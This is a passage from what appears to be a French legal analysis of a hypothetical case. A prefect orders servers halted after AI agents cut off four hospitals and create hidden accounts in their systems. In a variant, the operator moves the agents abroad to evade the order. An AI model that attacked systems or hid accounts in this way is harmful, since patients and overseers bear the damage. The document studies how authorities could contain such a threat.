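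The first lockdown decree, the Premier ministre's *Décret no 2020-260 du 16 mars 2020 portant réglementation des déplacements* (2020), is almost as short. After a few lines on its legal basis, it bans people from leaving home until 31 March, with five exceptions. The ban took effect at noon on 17 March, giving people a night and a morning to prepare.

The order closing businesses two days earlier had gone less smoothly. Véran, the health minister, signed it on 14 March, replaced its main article on the 15th and corrected it again on the 16th. The second correction let opticians and car hire firms stay open and exempted courtrooms. Philippe signed a separate decree to bring it into force immediately, since a general rule normally takes effect the day after publication. An order addressed to a company takes effect when the company receives it, so the prefect avoids that delay but has no time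 to notice a missing exception before the order applies.

In the file, the operator also uses 60 of the 200 servers for other customers. One of those customers is an ambulance service that relies on the model to sort emergency calls.

| Clause | Badly drafted order | Corrected order | Fault cured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Under the state of emergency | Under article L. 2215-1, in view of the urgency | The 1955 law has no measure for these machines, and anything based on it ends with the emergency |
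| Facts | AI agents threaten public safety | Since 3:10 a.m. programs on the servers in annex 1 have cut off four hospitals, according to Anssi's note | A judge has nothing to check |
| Target | The AI company | The cloud provider, which controls the servers, and the operator, which controls the agents | Neither company knows what it must do |
| Technical scope | Shut down the data centre | Disconnect the 200 servers, freeze the agents and erase nothing | The order affects 4,800 unrelated servers and may destroy evidence |
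| Copies | Nothing | Do not move the agents or their saved copies to other machines | The operator can obey and continue elsewhere |
| Exceptions | Nothing | Keep the ambulance service's connection open for emergency calls only | The halt endangers other patients |
| End date | Until order returns | From service until 11 a.m. on 15 January | The halt has no fixed end |
| Alternatives and review | Nothing | Anssi tests milder measures. The prefect reviews the order every 24 hours and ends it once one works | The halt can outlast the need for it |
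| Work and payment | The police will enforce this order | The two technicians in annex 2 do the work until 11 a.m. on 15 January, and the state pays for their services | A requisition must specify the task and its duration |
| Signature and appeal | For the government | The prefect's name, office and signature, and the two-month limit for going to the administrative court in Versailles | The author is uncertain, and the time limit doesn't start to run |

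The Conseil d'État found the end-date and alternatives clauses missing from the TikTok block. Attal's decision wasn't in writing, so the government also had no dated statement of its reasons.

A precise list of servers would not cover a server that nobody has found yet, and the agents may be running there too. The order could let Anssi add servers by written notice if it traces the same attack to them, provided the prefect confirms each addition the same day. Allowing Anssi to add any "suspicious" machine would make the order's scope as vague as the bad draft's.

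### Days 1 to 3: the operator goes to court

On Wednesday 13 January the operator files a 48-hour application in Versailles, but it may wait longer than two days for a ruling. The applicants in the TikTok case waited six. According to the Conseil d'État's *Décision n° 494320* (2024), the judge held a hearing four days after they filed and accepted further evidence until noon the next day. With a similar delay here, the ruling would come after the first order had ended.

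The operator's most ambitious argument is that "any useful measure" doesn't include disconnecting servers. The government need only reply that the point is unsettled, so the operator should save it for an application to suspend the order.

The operator's best argument is that the order is too wide, since 60 of the servers also do work unconnected to the attack, and that the operator had offered to disable the agents' tools. The government can answer that at 11 a.m. nobody could separate the two kinds of work, and that waiting until evening would have left the hospitals without records for another working day. But this answer gets weaker every hour. Once the technicians have moved the other customers' work to clean servers, the government should reconnect that work without waiting for the judge.

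Finally, the operator can argue that the danger has passed because the agents are frozen, and that it is losing 2 million euros a day. The government would reply that the agents had created hidden accounts in the hospitals' systems, and that restarting the agents before Anssi had closed those accounts could renew the attack. It should produce the list of accounts, because this claim is easy to prove and would look suspicious without evidence.

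The first order's short duration helps the government. A judge may see no urgency in suspending a halt that ends on Friday morning, and the prefect may then sign another. The government could avoid a ruling for weeks this way. The operator should challenge each renewal as soon as it receives it and ask the judge to consider the total length of the halt. Judges would have good reason to agree, since the operator's losses accumulate from one three-day order to the next.

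### Day 12 and month 2

In this case the prefect renews the order on 15 January for a week, on the 22nd for two weeks, and then for shorter or longer periods as the tests require. Each renewal is a new decision with new reasons.

| Date | What expires | Effect on the halt | What the record of alternatives must show by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January, 11 a.m. | The first order | Ends unless the prefect signs another | When the operator disabled the agents' tools, and why that wasn't enough |
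| 24 January, 8 p.m. | The state of emergency | None | A trial restart on an isolated network, with a person approving each action |
| 12 March | The security alert | None directly, but urgency is now hard to show | Independent tests of every function still off, with a reason for refusing each partial restart |
| 12 April | The last order | Ends | Whether the remaining risk justifies asking for another legal basis |

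#### Day 12: the state of emergency

The twelve days that begin at 8 p.m. on 12 January end at 8 p.m. on Sunday 24 January. To have a statute in force by then, the government should adopt a bill on Wednesday the 20th, since even the very fast extension of November 2015 took three days. It therefore has until about day 8 to decide whether to seek an extension. In May 2024 Gérald Darmanin, then interior minister, reminded the Assemblée nationale that the government had until the following Monday to decide what to do about the state of emergency then in force, and the government let it expire.

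Experience in New Caledonia suggests that an extension would add little here. A speaker told the law committee of the Assemblée nationale that the minister signed 17 house arrest orders in the first three days, 12 in the next three and none after 21 May, and took this as proof that the emergency became less useful with time. Darmanin told the Assemblée that police had carried out only five of 23 planned searches, because restoring order had come first and the targets were hostile. A data centre in Essonne is easier to reach, but investigators will have most of its evidence by day 12.

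Under the 1955 law, as published on Légifrance, measures taken under the state of emergency, such as a ban on vehicles near the site, end when the emergency does. The halt continues because it rests on a different law. Something similar happened in New Caledonia. The high commissioner restricted movement around Nouméa on 14 May, a day before the emergency began, according to the Haut-commissariat de la République en Nouvelle-Calédonie's *Point de situation n° 2 sur les graves troubles à l'ordre public* (2024). He then imposed a curfew under the emergency. When the emergency ended, the Haut-commissariat kept a curfew from 6 p.m. to 6 a.m., which by then needed another legal basis.

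If the prefect had used the badly drafted order, the operator could argue that its servers were free to restart at 8:01 p.m. that Sunday. The prefect would need a new order, with new reasons, ready to serve at that moment.

#### Month 2: the security alert

During the 2026 debate, deputies questioned why the government should be able to declare an alert by decree. Catherine Vautrin, the armed forces minister, told the Assemblée nationale that requiring a statute would be a legal anomaly, because the other emergency regimes begin by decree. Parliament must approve any extension beyond two months, which in this scenario end on 12 March 2027. Parliament customarily stops sitting several weeks before a presidential election, so the government might need the vote in February or have to recall members.

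The election would be less likely to end an extended alert than to end an extended state of emergency, because the extension of an emergency lapses soon after the government resigns. *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* has no such rule for an alert.

If the alert ends on 12 March, hospitals no longer have to report incidents under it, and officials lose the power to depart from regulations. Hospitals that have started buying protective software under the faster contract rules have four months to finish choosing a supplier. They can also cite the end of the alert as a public-interest reason for cancelling a signed contract.

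The prefect's order is still in force, but it requires urgency, and two months is a long time for an urgent measure. By March it should cover only the functions that have failed a test, perhaps the agents' ability to log in to outside systems. The prefect should record why the operator can't restore those functions with human approval or for a few trusted customers. If the only reason is that nobody has tested these options, the prefect should expect to lose in court.

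In the third month, the prefect should let the order expire on 12 April. Criminal investigators can keep the evidence they need, and the European Commission can restrict a general-purpose model under the AI Act. If neither is enough, the government should ask Parliament for a specific power, because a prefect's emergency order is a poor way to regulate a product permanently.

### If the operator moves the agents abroad

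In a variant of this case, the operator moves the agents to servers it rents in another country at 11:20 a.m. on 12 January, after the prefect has signed but before the gendarmes arrive. Anssi's call at 9 a.m. may have prompted the move. Looking for milder measures carries this risk because officials have to ask the operator about them, and asking warns the operator. They could reduce the risk by calling only once the gendarmes are at the data centre, or by first asking the cloud provider to watch for large transfers.

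The technicians disconnect the 200 servers anyway, but the attack continues. The clause against moving copies came too late, because it binds the operator only after the operator receives the order. More orders from French prefects would reach only machines in France. State services might be able to enter the foreign servers under the Defence Code, but doing so without the other country's consent could violate its sovereignty.

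The best remaining option is an order to the operator's staff in France. If engineers in Essonne can stop the agents from their desks, the prefect can order them to do so. The order would govern what people do in Essonne, and the hospitals it protects are in France. The operator might still object that a prefect has no authority over servers abroad, and no French court appears to have ruled on such an order. If only people abroad have the passwords, the prefect loses this option too.

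The government should contact the foreign cloud provider at the same time. Providers usually forbid customers to attack other systems, so this one can suspend the account without an order. If it offers services in the EU, a French prosecutor can also use the EU's electronic evidence rules to demand data from it, within eight hours in an emergency. The data would help identify the machines, but the rules don't let the prosecutor stop them.

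A request to the foreign government may be the only way to compel the provider. Countries that have joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime keep a contact point open day and night, mainly to preserve evidence and find suspects. The foreign authorities can order a shutdown only if their own law allows it. A hospital whose patients were suffering probably couldn't get a French court to order the government to make the request. In July 2026 the Conseil d'État (2026) held that courts can't review a decision on a citizen's repatriation if it would require negotiations with foreign authorities or action on foreign territory, and by analogy the same limit would apply to a request for a shutdown.

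While it waits, the government can protect the victims. French network operators can filter traffic from the new servers, and hospitals can close the connections the agents use. The agents may return from other addresses, so Anssi has to keep updating the filters. The August 2026 law also lets intelligence services search connection data automatically for signs of foreign interference or threats to national defence. But an oversight commission has 30 days to give its opinion on a first request, and the government can't use the urgent procedure to avoid the wait.

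In this variant, the security alert would be more useful than the halt order. Its incident reports would show where the agents had reappeared, and its access permits would require hospitals to examine their remote connections. The government would therefore have a stronger reason to ask Parliament for an extension before 12 March, even though the 200 servers in Essonne had been harmless since the first morning.
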